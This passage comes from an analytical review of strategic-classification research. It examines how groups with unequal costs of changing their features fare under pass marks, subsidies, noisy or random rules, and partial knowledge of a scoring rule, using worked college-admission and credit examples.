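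Hu and colleagues add that two families may face the same price and want the place equally, but the family with less money gives up more by paying.

The changes people make to their features can sometimes show whether groups differ in their costs or in how much they value the score. Valuing the score less shrinks every change by the same proportion. If the higher-cost group in the running example had the other group's costs but valued points half as much, its members would raise both features by 0.25. They actually raise the first by 0.25 and the second by 0.167, so valuing the score less cannot fully explain their behaviour. When one group's costs are a constant multiple of the other's, however, both explanations predict the same changes, so data on those changes cannot distinguish them.

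With a continuous score, people's starting points don't affect how much they gain. If the higher-cost group started 0.2 points lower on average, it would finish 0.617 points lower, which is the original 0.2 plus the 0.417 gap caused by unequal costs.

With a pass mark, people's starting points affect their response, because they change their features only if the shortfall is small enough to be worth closing. If acceptance is worth 1, the largest shortfall worth closing is 1.22 points in the lower-cost group and 0.82 points in the higher-cost group.

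When both groups have the same starting scores but different costs, the effect depends on how far below the mark a person starts. People less than 0.82 points short pass in both groups, but the cost is 2.25 times as high for those in the higher-cost group. Between 0.82 and 1.22 points short, only lower-cost people pass. If both groups' starting scores were spread evenly over the two points below the mark, 61% of the lower-cost group and 41% of the higher-cost group would pass. Lower-cost people can also overtake higher-cost people who start ahead of them. With the mark at 6, a lower-cost applicant who starts at 5 will pass and a higher-cost applicant who starts at 5.1 will not.

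Milli and colleagues treat poor access to information as another cost, while Bechavod and colleagues model it separately, as a difference in how much of the rule each group can work out.

### Identical in what respect?

The formula requires the groups to have the same measured features before anyone responds to the rule, which is hard to check. In Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues could record people's behaviour in weeks when they paid nobody to change it. Iowa has no such baseline, because students know throughout high school that universities will look at their grades.

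Suppose two applicants both score 5 after responding to the rule in the running example. Without the rule, the lower-cost applicant would have scored 4.25 and the higher-cost applicant 4.67. So if two groups have equal scores under an existing rule, and one has had higher costs all along, that group would have scored higher without the rule.

Groups with identical features may also differ in true quality, because the same features can indicate different quality in each group. Hu and colleagues allow the standard for a qualified applicant to differ between groups, because research has found racial skew in SAT scores even before accounting for differences in access to test preparation. A lower score in one group can therefore indicate the same readiness for college as a higher score in another.

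People with the same true quality may have different features. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in a job application, which may suggest carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone writing in a second language. They also examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They think it plausible that Black borrowers also face higher costs of raising their scores, since lower wages make it harder to pay off debt. Their theorems cover unequal features and unequal costs separately but not together. With a continuous linear score and quadratic costs, the total disadvantage is the sum of the two.

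The model gives the groups unequal opportunity by assuming that one can change its features more easily. One could object that this difference is itself relevant to the decision. A student who finds it easy to prepare for a test may also find it easy to prepare for university exams, and the college wants to know that. Frankel and Kartik raise this possibility for tests and for tasks at work. Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation that gaming can even make predictions more accurate if the people who game most easily are the ones the decision-maker is looking for. This seems more likely when people game easily because they are good at studying than when they do so because of a parent's income.

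### From unequal costs to unfairness

A score gap is a number, and it takes further premises to get from there to a complaint. The argument might run as follows:

1. Before people respond to the rule, both groups have the same distribution of true quality.
2. Responding to the rule does not change anyone's true quality.
3. Every change costs one group less, so that group ends up with a higher average score.
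4. A higher score brings something worth having, such as a cheaper loan.
5. The difference in costs comes from circumstances that people did not choose.
6. It is unfair if people of equal true quality receive unequal benefits because of circumstances they did not choose.
7. Therefore the score gap leads to unfair differences in what people receive.

The mathematics shows only that unequal costs lead to unequal scores. If responding to the rule actually improves people, the groups will differ in true quality by the time the decision-maker sees them. An objection to the unequal scores would then have to be that the groups had unequal chances to improve.

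Someone could accept all of this and still argue that some costs are chosen. A student who plays in a band every afternoon has less time to prepare for tests, and so chooses a higher cost. A student who doesn't much want to go to university will also respond less, and the model treats this as equivalent to a higher cost. Hu and colleagues are open to this objection because their definition of cost includes differences in how much people value being accepted. If a score gap came entirely from different tastes, many people would see nothing wrong with it.

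Hu and colleagues argue that people's ability to respond depends on their social circumstances as well as their interest in the outcome. A seventeen-year-old doesn't choose their parents' income, for example. The objection is also weaker for groups than for individuals. If band players are equally common in both groups, they lower both averages and contribute little to the gap. If they are more common in one group, it is reasonable to ask why. Tastes may also depend on costs, as when a student loses interest in university because their family could never afford it.

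Low spending is also poor evidence of a lack of interest. In the running example, members of the higher-cost group spend 0.167 each and members of the lower-cost group 0.375, although both groups value each point equally. Sometimes the same choice also takes more from some people than from others. The men and women who stopped their tenure clocks had all chosen to have a child, but the women lost more research time as a result.

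I think this reply refutes the claim that all costs are a matter of choice, but it doesn't show that none are. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* assumes in its model, rather than finds, that some inequalities are persistent and structural.

 

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* accordingly holds each group's costs fixed and does not ask where they came from.

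If people choose some of their costs and not others, the share of the gap due to unchosen costs depends on the order in which the costs are added. Suppose that circumstances raise each of the higher-cost group's coefficients by 1 and choices raise each by another 1, taking diag(2, 1) to diag(4, 3). Adding the circumstances first lowers the group's gain from 0.75 to 0.458, which accounts for 70% of the gap. Adding them after the choices lowers it from 0.458 to 0.333, which accounts for 30%. Each extra unit of cost lowers the gain less when costs are already high, so two people who consider only the unchosen part of the gap unfair could agree about which costs were chosen and still disagree about how large that part is.

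## What happens when the decision-maker anticipates the response

A decision-maker who expects applicants to raise their scores can set a higher pass mark to compensate. Suppose a college uses the rule from the running example and considers applicants qualified if their original score is at least 5. Changing features doesn't affect whether an applicant is qualified, and admission is worth 1 to everyone.

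If all the applicants belonged to the lower-cost group, each would be willing to raise their score by at most 1.22 points to be accepted. The college could then set the mark at 6.22. An applicant who started at 5 would just be willing to reach it and one who started at 4.99 would not, so the college would accept exactly the qualified applicants. If all the applicants belonged to the higher-cost group, who would raise their scores by at most 0.82 points, a mark of 5.82 would have the same result.

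### One mark for two groups

When both groups apply, no single mark is right for both.

| Pass mark | Lower-cost applicants accepted | Higher-cost applicants accepted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.82 | Those who started at 4.59 or above | Those who started at 5 or above | Accepts unqualified lower-cost applicants from 4.59 to 5 |
| 6 | 4.78 or above | 5.18 or above | Accepts unqualified lower-cost applicants from 4.78 to 5 and rejects qualified higher-cost applicants from 5 to 5.18 |
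| 6.22 | 5 or above | 5.41 or above | Rejects qualified higher-cost applicants from 5 to 5.41 |

Any mark between 5.82 and 6.22 causes both errors. A mark below 5.82 lets in unqualified people from both groups, and a mark above 6.22 keeps out qualified people from both, so the college has no reason to set one outside this range.

At any mark in the range, the two bands of errors have a combined width of 0.41, the difference between the groups' reaches. Raising the mark by 0.1 narrows the band of wrongly accepted lower-cost applicants by 0.1 and widens the band of wrongly rejected higher-cost applicants by the same amount. If the groups are the same size and starting scores are spread evenly around 5, the total number of errors is the same at every mark in the range.

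Starting scores are rarely spread evenly. At a selective college, there are usually fewer applicants at each higher score, so a band just below the cut-off contains more people than an equally wide band just above it. A college that wants as few errors as possible will then choose 6.22, and all its errors will be rejections of qualified higher-cost applicants. Where the cut-off is low and most applicants are above it, there may be more people just above it than just below, in which case the college will choose 5.82. If scores are evenly spread but one group is larger, the mark that is exact for the larger group produces the fewest errors.

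### When the college knows everything except who is who

Hu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. In their model, the decision-maker knows both groups' costs, the distribution of their starting features and the true standard for being qualified. Its only restriction is that it cannot treat the groups differently.

The analysis starts with a single feature between 0 and 1. Each group has an increasing cost function c, and raising the feature from x to y costs c(y) − c(x). Under the earlier *cost condition*, every increase costs the higher-cost group at least as much as the other group. The true cut-off may be the same for both groups or lower for the higher-cost group. The decision-maker incurs one penalty for each unqualified person it accepts and another for each qualified person it rejects.

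Whatever the two penalties are, the best mark lies between the one that is exact for the higher-cost group and the one that is exact for the lower-cost group. The decision-maker therefore wrongly accepts some lower-cost people, wrongly rejects some higher-cost people, or does both, and makes no other errors. All of these errors favour the lower-cost group, which already had the advantage.

Costs of this kind are separable, unlike quadratic costs. But the argument about errors still applies to the running example, because it only requires that each group have a reach and that the lower-cost group's reach be longer.

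Another of their results concerns where in the range the best mark lies. They assume that the groups are equally large, that their costs are proportional, that starting features are evenly spread and that both errors are equally bad. The decision-maker then picks the strictest mark in the range if c is convex, so that each further increase costs more the higher the feature already is. It picks the most lenient if c is concave, and all marks in the range are equally good if c is a straight line. Quadratic costs behave like the straight-line case rather than the convex one, because a person's reach is the same wherever they start.

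### Several features

When there are several features, Hu and colleagues assume linear costs, so people raise only the features that add the most to their score per unit of cost. They show that the decision-maker can still design a rule that classifies everyone in one group correctly, whichever group it chooses. They also state that any rule worth using never rejects a qualified member of the lower-cost group or accepts an unqualified member of the higher-cost group.

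The proof of the first part starts with any rule that rejects some qualified lower-cost people and extends it to accept everyone who would pass the rule that is exact for that group. This removes those errors without accepting any more unqualified people, because a lower-cost person can make any change that a higher-cost person with the same features can. The same argument works for quadratic costs.

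They say the second part follows similarly, but it can fail when the decision-maker is free to choose the weights. Suppose people are qualified if their two features add up to at least 1. Raising the first feature by one unit costs 1 in the lower-cost group and 2 in the higher-cost group, while raising the second by one unit costs 4 in both. There are three kinds of applicant.

| Applicant | Group | Starting features | Qualified |
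|---|---|---|---|
| P | Higher-cost | (0.30, 0.70) | Yes |
| Q | Higher-cost | (0.25, 0.74) | No |
| R | Lower-cost | (0, 0.69) | No |

To accept P but not Q, the college has to accept some combination of features that is worth reaching for P but not for Q. Every such combination has a second feature below 0.74, and all of them are worth reaching for R. The college must therefore reject P, accept Q or accept R. If applicants like Q are rare and the other two kinds are common, its best option is to accept everyone whose second feature is at least 0.945. P and Q can get there at a cost of less than 1, but R's cost would be 1.02. The only error is then accepting Q, an unqualified person from the higher-cost group.

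The college gains here by relying on the feature that costs everyone the same to change. Errors must all favour the lower-cost group when there is only one feature, or when the weights match true quality and the college can only move the mark, as in the running example. If the college can also change the weights, the errors need not all favour that group.

### Why a subsidy can hurt the people who receive it

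If unequal costs cause the errors, the college might want to pay part of the higher-cost group's costs. Hu and colleagues show that this can make both groups worse off.

In the paper's main example, the two groups are equally large, both have features evenly spread between 0 and 1, and both kinds of error count equally. The lower-cost group has a cost function of 8√x + x and a true cut-off of 0.4, while the higher-cost group has a cost function of 12√x and a true cut-off of 0.3. Without a subsidy, the college's best mark is 0.398. At this mark, the college classifies the higher-cost group without error but admits unqualified lower-cost applicants who started between 0.272 and 0.4.

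If the college can offer a subsidy, its best plan is to pay about 44% of the higher-cost group's costs and raise the mark to 0.546. In the lower-cost group, the new mark admits all the qualified applicants and no one else. In the higher-cost group, it rejects qualified applicants who started between 0.3 and 0.348, all of whom got in before. The table shows what happens to five applicants, with costs calculated from these functions.

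| Group and starting feature | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-cost, 0.32 | Accepted, pays 0.78 | Rejected |
| Higher-cost, 0.35 | Accepted, pays 0.47 | Accepted, pays 0.99 |
| Higher-cost, 0.45 | Accepted, pays nothing | Accepted, pays 0.46 |
| Lower-cost, 0.35 (unqualified) | Accepted, pays 0.36 | Rejected |
| Lower-cost, 0.45 | Accepted, pays nothing | Accepted, pays 0.64 |

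No applicant in either group gains, but the college does. Its errors fall from 6.4% to 2.4% of all applicants, and this reduction is worth more to it than the subsidy costs.

The subsidy lets higher-cost applicants raise their scores further, so the college can raise its admission threshold and reject fewer qualified people from that group than it would at the same threshold without the subsidy. Lower-cost applicants have to meet the higher threshold without a subsidy, while for higher-cost applicants the extra increase in score costs more than the subsidy saves.

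The same thing can happen with quadratic costs. Suppose the college in the running example starts with a mark of 5.82. If it pays 56% of the higher-cost group's costs, that group's reach rises to 1.22, and the college can move the mark to 6.22 and make no errors. A higher-cost applicant who started at 5 pays 1, the full value of admission, with or without the subsidy. One who started at 5.4 pays 0.45 after the subsidy, up from 0.26 without it.

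But if the mark was already 6.22, the college has no reason to raise it. With the same subsidy, the qualified higher-cost applicants between 5 and 5.41 then get in, and others in their group save money. The harm comes from the higher mark, and Hu and colleagues note that a conscientious decision-maker can avoid it by classifying people as it did before the subsidy.

Another option is a flat subsidy, which covers each person's costs up to a fixed amount. In some cases both groups then lose on average, though a few individuals gain. The harm varies a lot. In one example with linear costs, the college pays only 0.6% of the higher-cost group's costs and raises the mark from 0.55 to 0.552, a change hardly anybody would notice.

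Another of the paper's examples compares three situations. A unit of the feature costs 3 in the lower-cost group and 4 in the higher-cost group, and the true cut-offs are again 0.4 and 0.3. Without a subsidy, the college picks a mark that makes the two kinds of error about equally common. A group's average payoff is the share of the group accepted minus the average cost paid. The payoffs below are calculated from the paper's figures.

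| | Pass mark | Average payoff, lower-cost group | Average payoff, higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change features | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| People can change features | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| People can change features, with a subsidy | 0.733 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The college and both groups would prefer that nobody could change their features. Even the lower-cost group, which can change its features more easily, loses more by making changes than it gains from wrongful acceptances.

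### What a stricter mark costs qualified people

An exact mark can still impose high costs on qualified applicants. With a mark of 6.22, a qualified lower-cost applicant who started at 5.5 has to gain 0.72 points only because the college expects unqualified applicants to do the same. Milli and colleagues define *social burden* as the average of the lowest cost at which each qualified person could be accepted.

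In this model, every set of features has an *outcome likelihood*, the probability that a person with those features is qualified. Changes that raise the likelihood cost something, and all other changes are free. Any rule is then equivalent to a pass mark on the likelihood. A decision-maker who ignored people's responses would set the mark at 0.5. One who anticipates them gets the most accurate results by setting it at the highest likelihood that a person who starts at 0.5 would still find worth reaching.

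Raising the mark from 0.5 to this optimum can only improve accuracy, because the people it newly excludes are more likely than not to be unqualified. The burden can't fall, because a higher mark is never easier to reach. If the mark rises enough to change the accuracy, some people who used to be accepted no longer are. Acceptance must have become harder for them, and some people with the same features are qualified, so any gain in accuracy comes with a heavier burden.

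Milli and colleagues also prove that raising the mark widens the gap in burden between groups under either of two conditions.

If qualified people have the same features in both groups but every change costs one group κ > 1 times as much, the gap between the groups' burdens is κ − 1 times the lower-cost group's burden. The gap therefore grows whenever that burden does.

The other is that costs are equal but qualified people in one group tend to have lower likelihoods. This result also requires that raising the mark adds at least as much to the cost for people who start further below it. Linear costs and costs that rise with the square of the distance meet this requirement. Costs that level off with distance do not, because raising the mark then adds little to the cost for people far below it.

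Quadratic costs violate the assumption that other changes are free, because swapping one feature for another takes effort even when the score stays the same. But the minimum cost of reaching a pass mark depends only on the shortfall. The conclusions therefore still hold if the score ranks people correctly by likelihood and the college changes only the mark, not the weights. In the running example, closing any given shortfall costs the higher-cost group 2.25 times as much. If qualified applicants' starting scores are spread evenly from 5 to 7, the burdens are as follows.

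| Pass mark | Burden, lower-cost group | Burden, higher-cost group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.82 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 6.22 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

Social burden counts what it would cost each qualified applicant to pass, even if the applicant gives up. At a mark of 6.22, for example, it includes this cost for qualified higher-cost applicants with scores between 5 and 5.41, who don't try to pass. Actual spending per qualified applicant is lower in the higher-cost group (0.14) than in the lower-cost group (0.20) because so many higher-cost applicants don't try. An earlier version of the paper by Milli and colleagues describes the unspent amount as a hypothetical cost that blocks people from being accepted.

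Milli and colleagues prefer this measure because it doesn't depend on people responding optimally, which they doubt happens in practice. When they instead measure what qualified people gain after costs, they find that greater accuracy still makes those people worse off, but the gap between groups doesn't always widen as the mark rises. With a mark of 9 in the running example, no applicant who started between 5 and 7 would try to pass. Both groups would gain nothing, so the gap in gains would be zero, while the gap in burden would be very large.

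To illustrate the theory, they used the American credit scores mentioned earlier, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. On this scale, lenders typically require a score of about 58 for their best rates. They counted borrowers as having defaulted if they were at least 90 days late on some debt during the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed that each point costs a fixed amount to gain, and calculated the gap in burden between Black and white borrowers who repaid, for every cutoff from 0 to 100. The gap grew as the cutoff rose, and it grew faster when points cost more. It grew faster still when points also cost Black borrowers more than white borrowers.

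This exercise uses a real distribution of scores but invented costs. When both groups face the same linear costs, the gap in burden is the cost of a point times the difference in the groups' average shortfalls. The result therefore follows from the lower scores of Black borrowers who repaid. The data don't show what it would have cost them to reach a given score, or whether anyone tried.

Milli and colleagues conclude that the best mark usually lies somewhere between one that ignores gaming and one that prevents it as far as possible. A disaster relief agency, for example, doesn't want to waste aid on people who exaggerate their need, but it also can't ask people who have lost their homes to go to great lengths to prove their need. They add that a somewhat lower mark can be stable, in the sense of a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side wants to change its choice given what the other is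 doing. Suppose all applicants in the running example are lower-cost and their starting scores are evenly spread. Everyone who changes features ends up exactly at the mark, and the college is content to accept them as long as at least half are qualified, which is true at every mark from 5.61 to 6.22. The social burden at 5.61 is an eighth of what it is at 6.22, though the college also accepts many more unqualified people.

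### Lotteries and noisy scores

With a sharp pass mark, a tiny change in score can turn a certain rejection into a certain acceptance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) examines whether making the chance of acceptance rise gradually with the score could help both the decision-maker and the people being judged.

In their simplest example, half the population has a feature of 1 and the other half has a feature of 2. Only the second half is qualified, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the decision-maker accepts everyone with a 2, the unqualified half will move to 2, and the decision-maker will classify only half the population correctly. No other deterministic rule does better. A random rule can do better by accepting every 2 and accepting each 1 with probability 0.5. Moving to 2 would then raise a person's chance of acceptance by 0.5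 at a cost of 0.5, so nobody moves. The decision-maker now classifies 75% of people correctly, and nobody incurs a cost.

Braverman and Garg define the *efficiency* of a rule as its accuracy minus the cost to qualified people of changing their features. For a broad class of cost functions, they prove that at least one maximally efficient rule gives nobody a reason to change. This rule raises the chance of acceptance so gradually that the gain from changing features never exceeds the cost.

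However, a lottery is hard to sustain. Once the 1s have stayed where they are, the decision-maker can see exactly who is qualified and would do better to reject all the 1s. People who foresee this will not trust the lottery. The paper proves that the decision-maker faces this temptation whenever a random rule is more accurate than every non-random rule. Some institutions also can't use lotteries because the law requires them to treat applicants with identical features the same way.

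Noise in the features has a similar effect, and the decision-maker can't remove it later. A student can cram to raise their expected test score, but they can't control how well they sleep the night before. If the pass mark is fixed and the test is noisy, a little extra preparation raises the chance of passing only slightly. Braverman and Garg suggest that policymakers could deliberately create this kind of noise by limiting the information institutions may use.

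They apply the idea to two groups with identical qualifications and different linear costs. Without noise, and provided the costs don't differ too much, the most accurate single mark is less accurate for the smaller group, whether that group's costs are higher or lower. It is closer to the mark that suits the larger group. If the test has enough normally distributed noise, nobody in either group finds a change worthwhile, and the mark is equally accurate for both.

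Noise causes mistakes of its own, but a noisy test can still be more accurate overall than a precise one. In the paper's numerical example, the groups are equally large and one group's costs of changing features are ten times the other's. If accuracy is measured as the improvement over rejecting everyone, the paper's formulas imply that the noisy test keeps 91% of the accuracy the decision-maker would have if nobody could change their features, while the precise test keeps 88%. Under the paper's limits on how far the groups may differ, noise improves accuracy for equal-sized groups only if one group's costs are at least about four times the other's. When the groups are more similar, the decision-maker has to give up some accuracy to treat them equally.

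These results hold only partly under quadratic costs, where the first small change has almost no cost. People then have a reason to make some change whenever a higher score raises their chance of acceptance, even slightly. Suppose the score in the running example had normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. Lower-cost applicants would raise their expected scores by up to 0.30 points and higher-cost applicants by up to 0.13, much less than the 1.22 and 0.82 points that some of them would gain under a sharp mark. The lower-cost group would still have an advantage.

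### If the college can tell the groups apart

In the model of Hu and colleagues, the decision-maker knows what it costs each group to change their features, but still makes errors. With a mark of 6 in the running example, everyone who changes their features ends up with a score of exactly 6, including unqualified lower-cost applicants who started at 4.8 and qualified higher-cost applicants who started at 5.2. Knowing both groups' costs doesn't help the college unless it also knows which group each applicant belongs to.

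If the college knows each applicant's group and may act on it, the correction works. The college can set a mark of 6.22 for the lower-cost group and 5.82 for the higher-cost group and accept exactly the qualified applicants from each. Braverman and Garg make the same point about their own model. Separate marks also reverse the gap in social burden. In the example with starting scores spread evenly from 5 to 7, the burden is 0.20 for the lower-cost group and 0.14 for the higher-cost group. The higher-cost group benefits from a separate mark because the college has less gaming to guard against in that group. Similarly, Braverman and Garg prove that their efficiency measure is at least as high for the higher-cost group when each group has its own best rule.

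This solution requires the college to measure costs accurately. The earlier version of Milli and colleagues' paper says a decision-maker would probably have to learn these costs from data. If the college thought the lower-cost group's reach was 1.32 when it was really 1.22, it would set that group's mark a tenth of a point too high and reject qualified applicants who started between 5 and 5.1.

Costs also vary within groups. In the Kenyan phone experiment, the differences between individuals in how easily they could game were far larger than the average difference between people with and without strong technical skills. With quadratic costs, someone at the 90th percentile of ease would have about 1.6 times the reach of someone at the 10th. Separate marks for the two skill groups would do little to correct errors of that size.

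## When each group learns the rule from its own members

Two groups with the same costs can respond differently if they know different things about the rule. A borrower, for example, may know roughly how a cousin manages money and the cousin's credit score. Bechavod and colleagues model people who have only this kind of evidence. In their model, a group is a set of people who learn from one another, and each group may also have its own cost matrix.

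The decision-maker chooses a linear rule and keeps it secret. The first people in each group know nothing about the rule, so they don't change their features before receiving their scores. Later members see the features and scores of these first members of their own group, infer a rule from them, and respond to it as if it were the real one.

### What a group can infer

Suppose the rule is w = (1, 0.5) and the cost matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Someone who knows the rule changes their features by (1, 0.5), which raises their score by 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 points.

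Now suppose that each member of a group has the same value for both features. A member with features (1, 1) scores 1.5 and a member with (2, 2) scores 3. These scores show that the two weights add up to 1.5, but not how the total divides between them. The weights could be (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) or (1.5, 0), and more examples from the same group would not show which.

Bechavod and colleagues assume that, among the rules that fit, people choose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. For this group that rule is (0.75, 0.75), so its members raise each feature by 0.75. Under the real rule they gain 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125 points, slightly less than the 1.25 they could have gained.

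The smallest rule is a *projection* of the real one. The real weights are the sum of two parts, (0.75, 0.75) and (0.25, −0.25). The first part lies along the line that contains all the group's members. The second is perpendicular to that line and adds nothing to any member's score, because 0.25 times one feature cancels −0.25 times the other. The group's data therefore contain no information about the second part, and the projection Π removes it.

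The same reasoning works for any number of features. The features of a group's members, together with all their weighted sums, form a line, a plane or a larger flat space through the origin. Every rule that fits the scores consists of Πw, the part of w inside that space, plus something at right angles to it. The extra part makes the rule larger without improving the fit, so the smallest rule is Πw. People then choose their best response to Πw instead of w, which gives

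Δx = A⁻¹Πw.

A group's narrow view of the rule can matter more than high costs. The next table uses the running example's cost matrices, diag(2, 1) and diag(4, 3), with three possible views of the same rule.

| What the group's members are like | Inferred rule | Gain in score, lower-cost group | Gain in score, higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|---|
| They vary in both features independently | (1, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.333 |
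| Their two features are always equal | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Their first feature is always zero | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.083 |

If the lower-cost group learns only the second feature's part of the rule and the higher-cost group learns the whole rule, the higher-cost group gains more. In the middle row, the lower-cost group happens to gain as much as it would with full knowledge, but its cost is 0.422 instead of 0.375 because it puts too much effort into the second feature.

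### A decision-maker that wants people to improve

Bechavod and colleagues assume the decision-maker wants to raise true quality as much as possible, whereas the college in the previous section wanted to classify people correctly. They judge true quality on people's changed features, so group g improves by w*·A_g⁻¹Π_g w. The decision-maker adds up the two groups' average improvements, so a small group counts as much as a large one. It must use the same rule for both groups, and the squares of the rule's weights can't add up to more than 1. Without such a limit, it could always get more improvement by doubling every weight.

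The total improvement is a weighted sum of the entries of w, so the best rule points in the direction of the coefficients:

w ∝ (Π₁A₁⁻¹ + Π₂A₂⁻¹)w*.

The rule that maximizes the groups' total improvement is generally not w*. In the paper's example, true quality has weights w* = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and both groups have identity costs. The first group can learn the weights on features 1 and 3, and the second group those on features 2 and 3. If the decision-maker uses w* as its rule, each group improves by 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, for a total of 10/9, or about 1.11. If it uses equal weights of 1/√3 instead, the total is 2/√3, or about 1.15, which is the maximum. The third feature matters least to true quality, but the best rule gives it extra weight because both groups will respond to it.

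To find this rule, the decision-maker needs to know w*, both cost matrices and both projections. The paper proposes learning them by experiment. The decision-maker first gives every feature a weight of zero, so that nobody has a reason to change, and records people's features and outcomes. It then introduces a rule, waits for people to learn about it and compares each group's average features before and after. A bank that did this would have to lend for a while without regard to the score and wait to see who repaid.

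### How a well-meant rule can make a group worse

The paper's most surprising result is that the rule with the greatest total improvement can lower the true quality of one group. The example has these ingredients:

- The first group has cost matrix A₁ = [[1, −2], [−2, 5]], written row by row, so raising one feature makes it cheaper to raise the other. Its members' two features are always equal.
- The second group has A₂ = [[4, 4], [4, 8]], so the two changes compete. Its members' first feature varies and their second is always zero.
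- True quality is w* = (0, a) with a > 0, so only the second feature matters.

The inverses are A₁⁻¹ = [[5, 2], [2, 1]] and A₂⁻¹ = [[0.5, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.25]]. The best direction for the rule is then Π₁A₁⁻¹w* + Π₂A₂⁻¹w* = (1.5a, 1.5a) + (−0.25a, 0) = (1.25a, 1.5a). The second group can see only the first of these weights, so it responds with A₂⁻¹(1.25a, 0) = (0.625a, −0.3125a). Its true quality changes by a × (−0.3125a) = −5a²/16. (Some stored copies of the paper have lost their minus signs. With 2 in place of −2 in A₁, the result would be a gain of 3a²/16.)

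Scaling the rule down to the permitted size gives w = (0.640, 0.768) and these responses:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred rule | (0.704, 0.704) | (0.640, 0) |
| Change in features | (4.93, 2.11) | (0.320, −0.160) |
| Change in true quality | +2.11a | −0.16a |

The decision-maker puts weight on a useless feature because the first group responds only to the sum of the two weights, and under the limit on squared weights, that sum is larger when the weight is spread over both features. Raising both features together takes the first group little effort, so it raises the one that matters. The second group sees a reward only for the first feature, so it works on that feature and neglects the other.

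Members of the second group end up worse off than if they had done nothing. They expect to gain 0.205 points at a cost of 0.102, but they gain only 0.082 because they didn't know that the second feature counted.

The decision-maker could avoid harming the second group by giving the first feature no weight. The second group would then infer that no feature affects the score and would not change its features, while the first group would improve by 1.5a instead of 2.11a. A decision-maker that cares only about total improvement would not do this, because the first group would improve by 0.61a less and the second would avoid a loss of only 0.16a.

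In this example, unequal costs alone are enough to lower the second group's true quality, and the group's ignorance of the full rule nearly triples the loss. If both groups knew the whole rule and their costs were unchanged, the best rule would be (0.814, 0.581), and the second group's true quality would still fall by 0.058a. The group would know that both features count, but the first would still carry more weight and the two changes would still compete.

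### When nobody is harmed

Bechavod and colleagues give two conditions under which the rule that maximizes total improvement harms neither group. One is that the groups' information doesn't overlap, meaning their spaces are at right angles. For example, one group might have information only about the first feature and the other only about the second. The decision-maker can then set each weight for the one group that responds to it, and has no reason to mislead either group.

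The other condition is that the groups' costs are proportional, so that every change costs one group the same multiple of what it costs the other. The paper states that no group is then harmed, whatever each group knows, and infers that differences in information alone can't make a group worse. This is not true in general. The proof infers that the product Π₂Π₁ is positive semidefinite (zᵀΠ₂Π₁z is never negative) from the fact that none of its eigenvalues is negative. That inference is valid only for symmetric matrices, and a product of two projections is often not symmetric.

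A counterexample needs only two features and identity costs for everyone. Suppose w* = (−1, 4), so the first feature, say the number of credit cards a person holds, slightly lowers true quality, and the second, say their savings, raises it a lot. In one group, members have no savings and differ only in their number of cards. In the other, each member's two features are equal.

| Rule | Group that sees only cards | Group with equal features | Total |
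|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to w*: (−0.243, 0.970) | +0.243 | +1.091 | 1.334 |
| Greatest total improvement: (0.316, 0.949) | −0.316 | +1.897 | 1.581 |

People in the second group can't tell the reward for cards from the reward for savings, so the decision-maker gets them to save more by rewarding both. People in the first group see only the reward for cards, so they take out more cards and become worse borrowers, even though every change is exactly as hard for them as for the other group.

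The guarantee does hold for proportional costs if each group knows the weights of some features and nothing about the rest, as in the example with three features. It also holds if the groups have the same information, or if one group knows the whole rule. In these cases the two projections give the same result in either order, so their product is symmetric, as the proof requires.

A decision-maker can also avoid harm by using w* as its rule, as the table shows. Bechavod and colleagues prove that w* harms no group whose costs are *decomposable*, meaning that changes inside the space the group can see don't affect the cost of changes outside it. If the rule with the greatest total improvement is also harmless to that group, so is any mixture of the two rules. They add that when everyone knows the rule, w* harms nobody, whatever the costs. They suggest that this gives a bank a reason to be more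 open, since it could predict accurately and also have better borrowers.

### How large the gap can be

Two groups can both improve and still improve by very different amounts. To isolate the effect of information, Bechavod and colleagues give both groups identity costs and compare the parts of w* that they can see. They define

r = ‖Π₁w* − Π₂w*‖,

the distance between the two parts, and prove that the difference in improvement is never more than r when the decision-maker maximizes the total. They call r the "information overlap proxy". The name is misleading, because r is zero when the groups see the same thing and grows as their views diverge.

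The bound is exact at both extremes. If both groups have the same view, r and the gap are both zero. If one group sees everything and the other sees nothing, r and the gap both equal the length of w*. Between these extremes, the gap can be much smaller than r. In the three-feature example, the groups see (2/3, 0, 1/3) and (0, 2/3, 1/3), so r is 0.94, but the groups improve equally.

The algebra behind the bound explains why. The gap is exactly

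(‖Π₁w*‖² − ‖Π₂w*‖²) / ‖Π₁w* + Π₂w*‖.

The numerator depends on how much of w* each group sees, not on whether they see the same part. Two groups with completely different information improve by the same amount if their parts of w* are equally long. Groups with equal costs have no gap for every possible w* only if their information is identical.

A group can improve much less than another and still be putting its effort where it does the most good among the features it knows about. Suppose one group sees only the first feature, the other sees only the second, and w* = (0.1, 0.995). The first group improves by 0.01 and the second by 0.99, because the feature the first group sees hardly matters. No other rule of the same apparent strength would have produced more improvement in either group. The paper measures this efficiency separately from the gap, as improvement per unit of the rule that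 a group can see.

### Simulations with credit and income data

Bechavod and colleagues applied the model to two public datasets. Taiwan-Credit has 24 features describing credit card clients and records whether they defaulted. Adult has about 50,000 records with 14 features and a label for whether the person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. They fitted a linear rule to the outcomes in each dataset and treated it as w*. They split the people into groups in three different ways, choosing categories that fit what they call folklore ideas about how people form social circles.

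To get each group's projection, they found the five directions that account for most of the variation in its members' features and assumed that the group could see the rule only along those five. They set all costs to the identity, calculated the decision-maker's best rule and used the formula to work out each group's response.

| Data and dividing line | Groups | Gap in improvement | Upper bound r |
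|---|---|---|---|
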